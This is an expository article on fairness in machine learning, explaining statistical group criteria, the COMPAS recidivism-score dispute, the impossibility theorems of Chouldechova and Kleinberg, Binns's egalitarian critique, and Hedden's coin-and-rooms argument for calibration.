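# Fairness in machine learning: statistical criteria, context and the individual case

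## What are statistical fairness criteria, and why can't a model meet them all?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether computer systems that learn from past data treat people justly. Courts, lenders, employers and welfare agencies use such systems to estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as default on a loan, commit another offence or claim a benefit incorrectly. The usual test for unfairness compares statistics of a system's output between social groups, for instance men and women or Black and white defendants. Researchers have proposed many such comparisons, and the philosophical paper *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven. Critics object that these comparisons leave out the setting in which a system operates and the circumstances of the person it judges. Several of the most natural comparisons also cannot all come out equal when the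 groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs.

### From recorded features to a decision

A predictive model is trained on records of past cases. Each record contains a person's *features*, such as age, employment and number of earlier arrests, and the *target outcome*, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, such as a new arrest within two years. Training produces a rule that links features to the outcome. The rule takes a new person's features and returns a *risk score*, often a probability between 0 and 1.

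In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain that a scoring rule cannot distinguish between people with identical recorded features, however much they differ in other ways. Suppose 30% of the people with a certain set of features go on to have the target outcome. The model can give them all a score of 0.3, which is correct for the group, but each person either will or will not have the outcome. Unless the features fully determine the outcome, some predictions about individuals will be wrong.

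To use a score in a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and the system then flags everyone whose score exceeds it. A judge or loan officer may weigh the flag with other things or act on it alone. Once the outcome is known, each person falls into one of four cells. "Positive" is used here as in a medical test, so a positive prediction is often bad news for the person.

| | Target outcome occurred | Target outcome did not occur |
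|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

This table gives four quantities. The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group that has the target outcome. The *false positive rate*, FPR = FP/(FP + TN), is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome. The *false negative rate*, FNR = FN/(FN + TP), is the share missed among people who do. The *positive predictive value*, PPV = TP/(TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FPR and PPV are easy to confuse because both involve false positives, but FPR divides by the number of people without the outcome and PPV by the number flagged. Much of the dispute over fairness criteria depends on that difference.

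### Four group criteria

A *group criterion* requires some statistic of a model's output to be equal across groups. Let R be a person's group (a or b), S the score, t the threshold, and Y the target outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if it does not). P(X | Z) is the share of people with Z who have X.

*Statistical parity* requires the same share of each group to receive the positive prediction:

P(S > t | R = a) = P(S > t | R = b)

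The appeal of statistical parity is clearest when the prediction leads to something people want, such as a job or a university place, and the institution has reason to want successful applicants to mirror the pool. Auditors seldom demand exact equality. A common test is the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to such fixed cut-offs because in small groups they often flag differences that are due to chance. A deeper objection is that statistical parity does not account for base rates. If two groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a model that predicted every case correctly would violate parity.

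*Error-rate parity* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(S > t | Y = 0, R = a) = P(S > t | Y = 0, R = b)

P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, R = a) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, R = b)

This criterion, also called "equalized odds" or "error rate balance", is based on the idea that people who behave the same way should have the same chances of each outcome. For example, a defendant who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be wrongly flagged as high risk whatever group he belongs to.

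*Predictive parity* requires the same share of flagged people in each group to turn out positive, which is to say equal PPV:

P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = a) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = b)

This criterion takes the point of view of the person reading the flag. If 70% of flagged men and 50% of flagged women go on to default, a lender who treats the flag as the same evidence for both will misjudge the risk for at least one group.

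*Calibration within groups* applies the same idea to the whole range of scores. Among people with score s, a share s should have the target outcome, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = s

*Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) explains the condition through weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days when she gives a 10% chance of rain, on 85% of the days when she gives an 85% chance, and so on. If the predicted outcome occurs for half of the Black defendants with a risk score of 0.8 and for all of the white defendants with that score, the score is too high for the first group and too low for the second. A weaker version of the condition drops the final "= s" and requires only that each score correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. It suits tools whose scores are ranks from 1 to 10 rather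 than probabilities.

Calibration is less demanding than it sounds. Stewart points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it assigns each person their group's base rate, yet an innocent person in the group with the higher rate may still feel wronged by it. Calibration also doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the flagged members of one group all score 0.9, and the flagged members of the other all score 0.6. If these scores are calibrated, PPV is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

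### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions drew public attention in May 2016, when the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk tool that many American courts and probation departments use. According to *Machine Bias*, COMPAS derives its scores from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

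Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched them to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. They treated a medium or high score as a flag because the developer's guide for practitioners describes both as drawing supervising agencies' attention. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the resulting counts.

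| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, so the Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely not to have been flagged. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

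The developer, Northpointe (since renamed equivant), maintained in its *Response to ProPublica* that the scales were equally accurate for both groups when analyzed with the right statistics. It meant PPV, which differs by four points between the groups and, if anything, in the opposite direction. The company described the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions.

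Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp offered a second defence, also in 2016, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, where they tested calibration in the weaker sense. Among defendants with a low score, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. Adding race to a statistical model that already included the score did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. They also objected to grouping medium and high scores together. When they counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This answers the complaint about the size of the rates, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rises from about two to nearly three.

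Differences in prior record don't fully explain the gap either. Among defendants with no new arrest, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and severity of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72, which is still substantial.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data set that inflated the share of people with new arrests to 45.1%, when the corrected figure is 36.2%. The error distorts PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding stands.

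Both sides were therefore right about the measure they had chosen. COMPAS came close to predictive parity and calibration but was far from error-rate parity. ProPublica attributed the difference to point of view, and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that a score may be unbiased for the sentencing judge but biased for the defendant. Neither side had established in the first exchange whether a better tool could have met both sides' criteria.

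### Why unequal base rates force unequal errors

It could not, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show why. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people with the target outcome and (1 − p)N without it. The system misses a share FNR of the first set and flags the rest, so

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, the false flags stand to the correct ones in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV:

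FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome. Substituting the two lines above gives the relation that Chouldechova published:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The derivation holds whether the flags come from software, a questionnaire or a judge's hunches. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the second and third factors are the same, so any difference in p produces a difference in FPR. The only exception is a PPV of 100%, which means there are no false flags.

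Two invented groups of 1,000 people make this concrete.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the target outcome | 600 | 300 |
| of whom flagged | 450 | 225 |
| People without the target outcome | 400 | 700 |
| of whom flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Positive predictive value | 450/600 = 75% | 225/300 = 75% |
| False negative rate | 150/600 = 25% | 75/300 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 150/400 = 37.5% | 75/700 = 10.7% |

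A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of positives in both. Yet people without the target outcome are three and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has twice as many flags, so at equal reliability it has twice as many false ones. It also has fewer people without the outcome, so its 150 false flags are among 400 people, while group B's 75 are among 700.

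One could equalise the error rates by flagging more people in group B who do not have the outcome, until the false positive rate there also reached 37.5%. This would raise the number of false flags in group B from 75 to about 262. PPV in group B would then drop to about 46%, meaning more than half of its flags would be wrong, while PPV in group A would stay at 75%.

The disparity can arise even if the system treats no one differently because of their group. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, gives an example in which everyone is either low-risk or high-risk, and 10% of low-risk people and 80% of high-risk people reoffend. The tool sorts everyone correctly and flags every high-risk person. The two groups differ only in the share of people who are high-risk, which is 60% in one and 50% in the other. PPV is 80% in both groups, but the false positive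 rates are 25% and 18%.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The first factor of the relation, p/(1 − p), is therefore about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The observed ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black than of white defendants among those who were later rearrested. Base rates therefore account for much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica reported.

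These base rates are rates of recorded arrest, however. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people counted as non-recidivists may have reoffended. If the chance of getting caught differs between groups, the measured base rates and the error rates computed from them will both be misleading. The relation still holds for the recorded data, whether or not they accurately reflect reoffending.

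Chouldechova describes three options for a designer when base rates differ between groups. The first is to keep PPV equal and equalise false positive rates, which makes false negative rates unequal. In Broward County that would have meant failing to flag around 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, whereas COMPAS missed 28%. The second is to keep PPV equal and equalise false negative rates, which leaves false positive rates unequal. The third is to give up equal PPV and equalise both error rates, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. She suggests that this may be preferable in at least some cases, because unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties. Suppose flagged defendants receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average gap in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the difference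 between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward rates and a range of zero to twelve months, that gap is about two and a half months.

The effect of equalising error rates on other measures depends on the data. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that when Chouldechova adjusted the COMPAS scores to equalise error rates between the groups, the share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The accuracy gap therefore widened from 4 to 10 percentage points. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% had false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3% respectively under a single threshold. Separate thresholds equalised the error rates, but PPV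 in the group with the lower base rate fell from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9%.

### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's relation concerns flags, but a similar conflict arises when the judge sees the score itself, with no threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues replace the two error rates with two conditions on average scores. *Balance for the negative class* requires people without the target outcome to have the same average score in each group, and *balance for the positive class* requires the same for people with it. They proved that no assignment of scores can satisfy both conditions together with calibration within groups unless the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

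The core of the proof is short. Suppose 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3. Their scores add up to 30, and calibration requires 30 of them to have the target outcome. Adding up over all the scores, the total for a group equals the number of its members who have the outcome, so the average score in the group is its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

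(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, the equation gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is 1, then x must be 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1, everyone without it scores 0, and prediction is perfect.

These exceptions are of little practical help. A questionnaire cannot predict human behaviour perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it, and the simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

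Statistical parity also conflicts with other criteria when base rates differ. Calibrated scores average out at the base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score. Statistical parity can also conflict with error-rate parity. The share of a group that gets flagged is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both error rates are equal across groups but p is not, the groups can have the same share flagged only when 1 − FNR equals FPR. The system then flags people with and without the target outcome at the same rate, so its flags do not help predict that outcome. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyses this second conflict and urges practitioners to examine base rates before they enforce or rely on statistical parity, which many legal and professional frameworks have adopted.

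Some pairs of criteria can be met together. If a model flags 300 people in each of the two invented groups, 225 of them correctly, it satisfies both statistical parity and predictive parity. However, its false negative rate is then 62.5% in group A and 25% in group B. Such combinations are limited, and a cleverer choice of criteria does not remove the limit. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations to every finite checklist of criteria, and recovers the earlier impossibility results as the checklist grows.

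Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how anyone should handle the conflict. Their proof applies to any method of assigning risk, including a panel of human experts, so dropping the software would not remove the problem. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used COMPAS after the first findings or the research that followed, which was also an implicit choice among the criteria. Someone who accepts the proof can still hold that a flag must indicate the same risk in every group, that people who would not reoffend must be equally likely to be flagged in every group, or that fairness strictly requires neither. The mathematics shows that where base rates differ, an imperfect model has to give up at least one of these equalities, but further theorems of this kind will not settle which one it should be or on what grounds.

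## What does Binns say these criteria leave out?

The impossibility results show that when base rates differ, a designer must give up one equality or another, but they don't determine which. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, drew on moral and political philosophy to help with that choice in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, published in 2018 in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Much of the paper surveys other people's theories, but Binns also argues that the usual accounts of what makes discrimination wrong fit algorithms badly. In his view, "fairness" in machine learning therefore stands for a variety of concerns about equality, which call for different things in different settings and often depend on facts that nobody has recorded.

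### From discrimination to equality

Many philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's attitudes. On this view, an employer who prefers a man to an equally qualified woman acts wrongly because he is hostile to women or prefers men. A scoring rule has no such attitudes, so it cannot discriminate in this sense. Binns allows that a developer may build in a bias on purpose or negligently overlook a disparity, and that a model may learn from the past decisions of prejudiced people. Outside such cases, he concludes, accounts based on intent do not transfer naturally to algorithms. The COMPAS dispute supports his conclusion, since ProPublica's complaint about false positives did not depend on anyone at Northpointe being hostile to Black defendants.

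Another account holds that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. Binns imagines an employer who rejects a smoker on evidence that smokers work less hard on average, and hires a less qualified non-smoker. If it is wrong to judge the smoker by how other smokers behave, then predictive models are wrong by design, because they give the same output to any two people with the same features. Binns does not endorse this conclusion. He reports the objection that the account is too broad, since generalisations about smokers do not obviously raise the concerns that generalisations about race or religion do. He also reports the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's argument that assessments that seem individual are generalisations too. Binns writes that if these critics are right, whether a generalisation is acceptable depends on who is misjudged, how many of them there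 are, and what it would take to be more accurate.

Binns then turns to egalitarianism, the idea that people should be treated as equals and that certain valuable things should be distributed equally. He describes "fairness" in this field as "a placeholder term for a variety of normative egalitarian considerations". Ruling out two accounts of discrimination does not rule out all of them, and he says only that equality "might provide a better footing". The rest of his argument does not depend on this step, because someone who thinks that algorithms do discriminate can still ask what equality requires of them.

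### What should be equal, and in which setting

Egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of. Binns lists welfare, resources such as income, and capabilities, meaning the ability and means to do certain things. Other egalitarians accept inequality in all of these as long as citizens have equal political standing. This disagreement affects how one should judge a model. Loan decisions and insurance premiums mainly distribute resources, whereas a system that bans people from an online discussion may affect their welfare or capabilities more directly.

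Group criteria count predictions and errors, and don't measure any of these things. Most work in the field also assumes that a given outcome is equally good or bad for everyone. Binns thinks this assumption may be safe for a refused loan but is doubtful for a recommender system, where people disagree about which results are better. Similarly, a forum ban can merely annoy one user but cut another off from most of her social contact, and equal rates of wrongful bans would not reveal the difference. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, goes further, arguing that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare.

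The appropriate kind of equality may also vary with the good at stake. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a society's goods belong to different spheres, each with its own principle of distribution. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, these principles come from the society's shared conventions, which give each good its "social meaning". Binns gives the example that a test for a job seems fair even though some people fail it, but a test for voter registration seems wrong even if everyone is allowed to take it, because the right to vote should not depend on talent or effort.

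Binns suggests that the suitable criterion may depend on the sphere. In the economic sphere, which for him includes job interviews and insurance, it may be "equality of opportunity". In machine learning this usually means that people who would actually do well have the same chance of selection in every group, which is one half of error-rate parity. In the civil sphere, a blunter criterion may be better. He suggests that airport security checks should perhaps fall equally on all groups even if base rates really differ, because over-examining one group damages social solidarity.

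Suppose that at the airport, 2 in 1,000 travellers in group A and 1 in 1,000 in group B carry something forbidden. A model selects 100 in every 1,000 from group A and 50 in every 1,000 from group B for a search, and catches all the carriers. In each group, 2% of searches find something, so the model satisfies predictive parity. But officers search innocent travellers in group A twice as often as those in group B. To satisfy statistical parity, they could search 100 in every 1,000 from each group, but then only 1% of searches in group B would find anything.

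In this case, statistical parity and error-rate parity require almost the same thing. Nearly all travellers are innocent, so equal search rates produce nearly equal false positive rates, here 9.8% and 9.9%. Binns's example gives a reason to prioritise equal burdens over equally productive searches, but it is a poor test of whether to prefer statistical parity to error-rate parity. The two criteria diverge when the target outcome is common, as rearrest was in Broward County.

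The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* has a simpler airport example. All passengers put their bags through the scanner, although some are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and many people regard this as the fair approach. Equality of opportunity is harder to defend as a criterion for hiring, because it protects only people who would do well in the job and offers nothing to those who never had the chance to acquire the skills. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 chapter from Cambridge University Press, questions whether merit is a neutral standard, since social conditions shape which talents people develop.

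Walzer's theory also applies to a model's inputs, though Binns does not use it that way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Complex Equality (Walzer)*, Walzer holds that nobody should receive one good merely because they possess another, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive. A court that detains people partly because they are unemployed lets their position in the labour market affect their liberty. Someone who accepts Walzer's principle could object to that even if the model's error rates were equal across groups.

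### Inputs that people did not choose

Luck egalitarians judge an inequality by whether the people who suffer it are responsible for it. As Arneson (1999) summarises the view, justice aims to eliminate, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Luck egalitarians call this "brute luck" (a congenital illness, for example) and contrast it with "option luck", the result of risks that a person chose to run and could have foreseen, such as losing a bet.

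Binns applies the distinction to the features in a model. The argument over COMPAS was mostly about race, but he objects to the tool's use of variables that people do not choose, such as belonging to a family, social circle or neighbourhood with more crime. These variables correlate with race in the United States, but his objection would stand even if they did not. A luck egalitarian should not tolerate someone being detained longer because of the family they were born into.

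The example is probably wrong about the recidivism scores themselves. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reconstructed the inputs from the company's documentation. They found age, age at first arrest, and scales for criminal involvement, violence, non-compliance, substance abuse, and work and education, but none for family or neighbourhood. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) also lists family criminality and neighbourhood as separate scales. However, its description of the recidivism score mentions criminal associates, so it is unclear whether "social circle" affects the score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an article of January 2018, equivant said that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a person's needs and that the risk assessment has only six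 inputs, which it did not name. Outsiders cannot check which inputs are used because the formula is secret. The family and neighbourhood scales appear alongside the risk scores in a *Sample Risk Assessment COMPAS Results* form, where a judge could take them into account.

Binns's objection still applies to other inputs. The work and education scale feeds into both recidivism scores, and people do not fully choose their schooling or job prospects. Age is a harder case because it is one of the best predictors of reoffending, yet a strict luck egalitarian would have to remove it because nobody chooses their age. Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS seems to depend heavily on age, and that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Any disadvantage may even out over a lifetime, since everyone is young at some point, but that is little comfort to someone detained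 at twenty. A designer who wants useful predictions will probably have to accept some unchosen inputs, and luck egalitarianism does not specify which ones.

The opposite rule, that people may be held to whatever they did choose, also has problems. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that luck egalitarianism abandons people who look after children or the sick. Most of these carers are women. Their work earns no market wage and leaves them poor or dependent on a partner, and a strict luck egalitarian must treat this as the result of a lifestyle they chose. She adds that, on the strictest version of the theory, people who build houses where floods or earthquakes are common have no claim to disaster relief, because they could have lived elsewhere. She concludes that equality should aim to end oppression and let people live as equals, not to compensate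 for bad luck. Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that she overlooks more moderate versions of the theory.

Binns draws on a proposal by the philosophers Jens Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen that would keep luck egalitarianism but protect carers. They hold that people should bear the disadvantages they create, but should not lose out for taking on a burden that already exists. A daughter who gives up her job to look after a sick parent, for example, did not create the parent's need for care. Binns extends this idea to a person who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to make a positive difference there. The choice is voluntary, but the person may deserve protection from its bad consequences.

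A feature such as "lives in a high-crime area" has the same value for someone who stayed to run a youth club, someone who cannot afford to move and someone who likes the low rent, though they differ in how responsible they are for living there. Northpointe's guide suggests that people with high neighbourhood scores may need help moving to a safer area. That might be good advice for many of them, but it would be odd advice for the person running the youth club.

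### History and representation

Some egalitarians care less about how unequal a situation is than about how it arose. Binns, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, calls this view "deontic" and illustrates it with racial profiling. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher, writes, "Statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act". If racial profiling does help police in the United States find offenders, that may be partly because of what the white majority does or fails to do. People who could change such a fact must ask whether they are justified in letting it remain true before they cite it to justify a policy.

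The four group criteria set out earlier cannot reflect this concern because they depend only on a person's group, score and recorded outcome. Two towns could have identical tables of flags and rearrests, with the groups' base rates differing in one town because of decades of exclusion from jobs and housing, and in the other because one group is younger. Every criterion would give the same result in both towns, though a deontic egalitarian would judge the two disparities very differently.

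Binns recommends that designers consider such history when they select features and decide which disparities to correct first. For COMPAS, he suggests looking at why the base rates are unequal, since that inequality creates the conflict between criteria. He concedes that this may not directly settle which criterion should apply.

Some unfairness does not arise from decisions about particular people. Binns gives the example of a state with several official languages, which may have a duty to represent each of them equally even if no individual speaker would otherwise lose anything. He places gender bias in word embeddings (the numerical representations of words that many language systems use) in the same category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two studies of search engines. In one, searches for terms like "Black girls" returned largely pornography. In the other, results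 that mentioned arrest records were 25% more likely to come up for Black-sounding first names than for white-sounding ones.

Binns says that the idea of unequal impact on groups does not apply to such cases. This seems too strong, since the study of first names compares rates between groups. But error-rate parity and predictive parity need a prediction about a person and an outcome to check it against, and a set of search results contains neither.

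### Three claims to keep apart

Binns ends by criticizing developers, who tend to start from a fixed list of legally protected classes without asking why the law protects them or how they relate to the task at hand. The data often lack the facts needed to answer such questions. Sometimes the protected characteristics themselves are missing, so the developer cannot calculate the group criteria directly. The data may also lack information about a person's responsibility or desert, such as their socio-economic circumstances, life experience and personal development. Binns doubts that training data and lists of protected classes can do justice to "idiosyncratic lives and differing social contexts".

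It is easy to read this phrase as a demand that someone look at each person separately. The paper makes two other claims, however, and treats this demand with much more reserve:

- The right fairness criterion depends on the context in which a model is used.
- The data omit facts that matter morally.
- Each person should be judged one by one, without generalising from other cases.

Binns argues for the claims about context and missing facts. In his discussion of discrimination, he explains why people find it attractive to demand that each person be judged individually, then reports serious objections to that demand. He does not declare the objections decisive, and his conclusion does not depend on rejecting them. He addressed the ideal of individual justice more directly in later work on human review. In a separate paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019),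 he argued that group criteria do not fundamentally conflict with the criterion of treating similar people similarly.

An example from *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* helps to separate the three claims. A system automatically fines every driver who exceeds the speed limit, including one who is rushing to hospital to see a sick relative. The system has no information about why a driver was speeding. A legislature could add an exception for emergencies and let drivers upload proof. This would provide better data, but the system would still apply one rule to everyone who met the same description, so it would not meet the demand for individual judgement. Letting an official hear each driver's story and decide without a rule would meet that demand. Neither remedy settles whether fines should fall equally on rich and poor districts, which is a question about context.

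The claims about context and about missing facts are also independent. An airport with complete information about every traveller would still have to decide whether to spread searches equally. Even if everyone agreed that a loan should go to whoever will repay it, the lender's records might not show that an applicant missed payments during a month in hospital.

### Is the fault in the criteria or in their use?

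Most of Binns's argument is against adopting a criterion without a reason. He does not say that false positive rates are meaningless or that developers should stop measuring them, and he suggests group criteria himself for job selection and airport checks. A developer who could explain why equal burdens matter for a particular security check would have answered much of his objection.

But some of the gaps would remain however carefully the developer chose the criteria. Criteria that depend only on group, score and recorded outcome, even in combination, cannot distinguish between disparities with different histories, or between a person who chose a disadvantage and one who did not. So if history and responsibility matter to fairness, meeting these criteria is not enough to show that a system is fair. A critic could reply that history and responsibility matter only to whether society is just,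 and that a prediction is fair if it is equally well founded for everyone. Binns assumes the broader meaning of fairness more than he defends it.

Binns gives decision-makers limited guidance. He argues against using the same default criterion everywhere and suggests criteria for a few settings, but it is less clear what to do in others. He warns that enforcing statistical parity between men and women in recidivism prediction could keep women in prison longer although they are less likely to reoffend. Yet he suggests that parity may be right for airport security screening even if base rates differ. Both cases involve public safety and a restriction on liberty, and he does not explain which difference between them justifies different answers. It could plausibly be the size of the burden, since a bag search takes minutes and a prison term lasts years, but the idea of separate spheres does not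 by itself explain why that would matter.

It can also be unclear which sphere a decision belongs to. Binns places insurance in the economic sphere. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, Walzer counts medicine among the necessities of a decent life, which have their own principle. A model that sets health insurance premiums could belong to either sphere. Appealing to shared conventions will not settle which one applies in a country where people disagree about whether health care is a market good.

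Later work has tried to connect principles to criteria more systematically. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, applies principles based on intentions, compensation, desert, consent and consequences to a sample risk-assessment model to show which sets of metrics each supports. A court could use this to see which metrics fit a principle such as desert, but it would still have to decide whether desert or compensation should prevail. Binns questions the whole approach in slides for a 2021 talk, *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, asking whether developers should turn overarching political principles into constraints on classifiers at all, and who is responsible for correcting an injustice. If a lender's applicants differ in income because of the schools they attended, the lender can change who gets a loan by setting a new threshold, but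 this does nothing to improve the schools.

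## Is any statistical criterion a requirement of fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness requires at most one of the statistical criteria, calibration within groups. If he is right, the impossibility results are less troubling than they look, because a designer can keep calibration and drop error-rate parity without giving up anything fairness requires. Other philosophers have defended some of the criteria he rejects, and in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Lily Hu disputes the usual case for calibration.

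Hedden treats each criterion as a proposed *necessary condition*, something that every fair algorithm must satisfy, so a single fair algorithm that violates it would refute the proposal. People disagree about whether any real algorithm is fair, so he invents one that he thinks nobody could fault. He considers only unfairness to a person because of a group the person belongs to, so he sets aside cases like an interviewer who marks a candidate down for poor eye contact, though that may be unfair to the candidate. He also judges only the predictions, not what people do with them.

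### Coins in two rooms

Each person in a population receives a coin at random and is separately assigned at random to room A or room B. Some coins are more likely to land heads and others tails, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, an algorithm uses the number on the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method would do better on average. The algorithm does not use the room assignments, and the labels are not a proxy for them, because people were assigned to rooms at random.

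In Hedden's example, each room holds 20 people. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins with the high label land heads, and so does 1 of the other 8. In room B, 6 of the coins labelled 0.6 land heads, and so do 4 of those labelled 0.4. The base rate is therefore 10 out of 20 in both rooms. Ten of Hedden's eleven criteria require the two rooms to match on one of these quantities:

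| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are correct | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
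| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

None of the rows match. Calibration, the eleventh criterion, holds because the score is the coin's true chance. Three quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 can be expected to get heads in either room, however the coins are divided. The other quantities pool people with different scores, so they depend on which coins are in the room. The impossibility theorems leave open the possibility that a fair algorithm could meet every criterion if base rates were equal. In this example base rates are equal, and a fair algorithm still fails ten of the eleven criteria.

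The example needs an uneven draw. With thousands of people in each room, random assignment would make the rooms, and therefore their rates, nearly alike. Hedden grants that the rooms also differ from race or gender, since they have no history of oppression and don't influence how a coin lands. He replies that one case, however unrealistic, is enough to refute a necessary condition. He also offers a version without coins, in which an algorithm predicts any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and its score always equals the person's true probability. Social injustice may have shaped the features it uses. If a random draw now splits the people it scores between two rooms, the same ten criteria can fail, yet the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly on account of their room.

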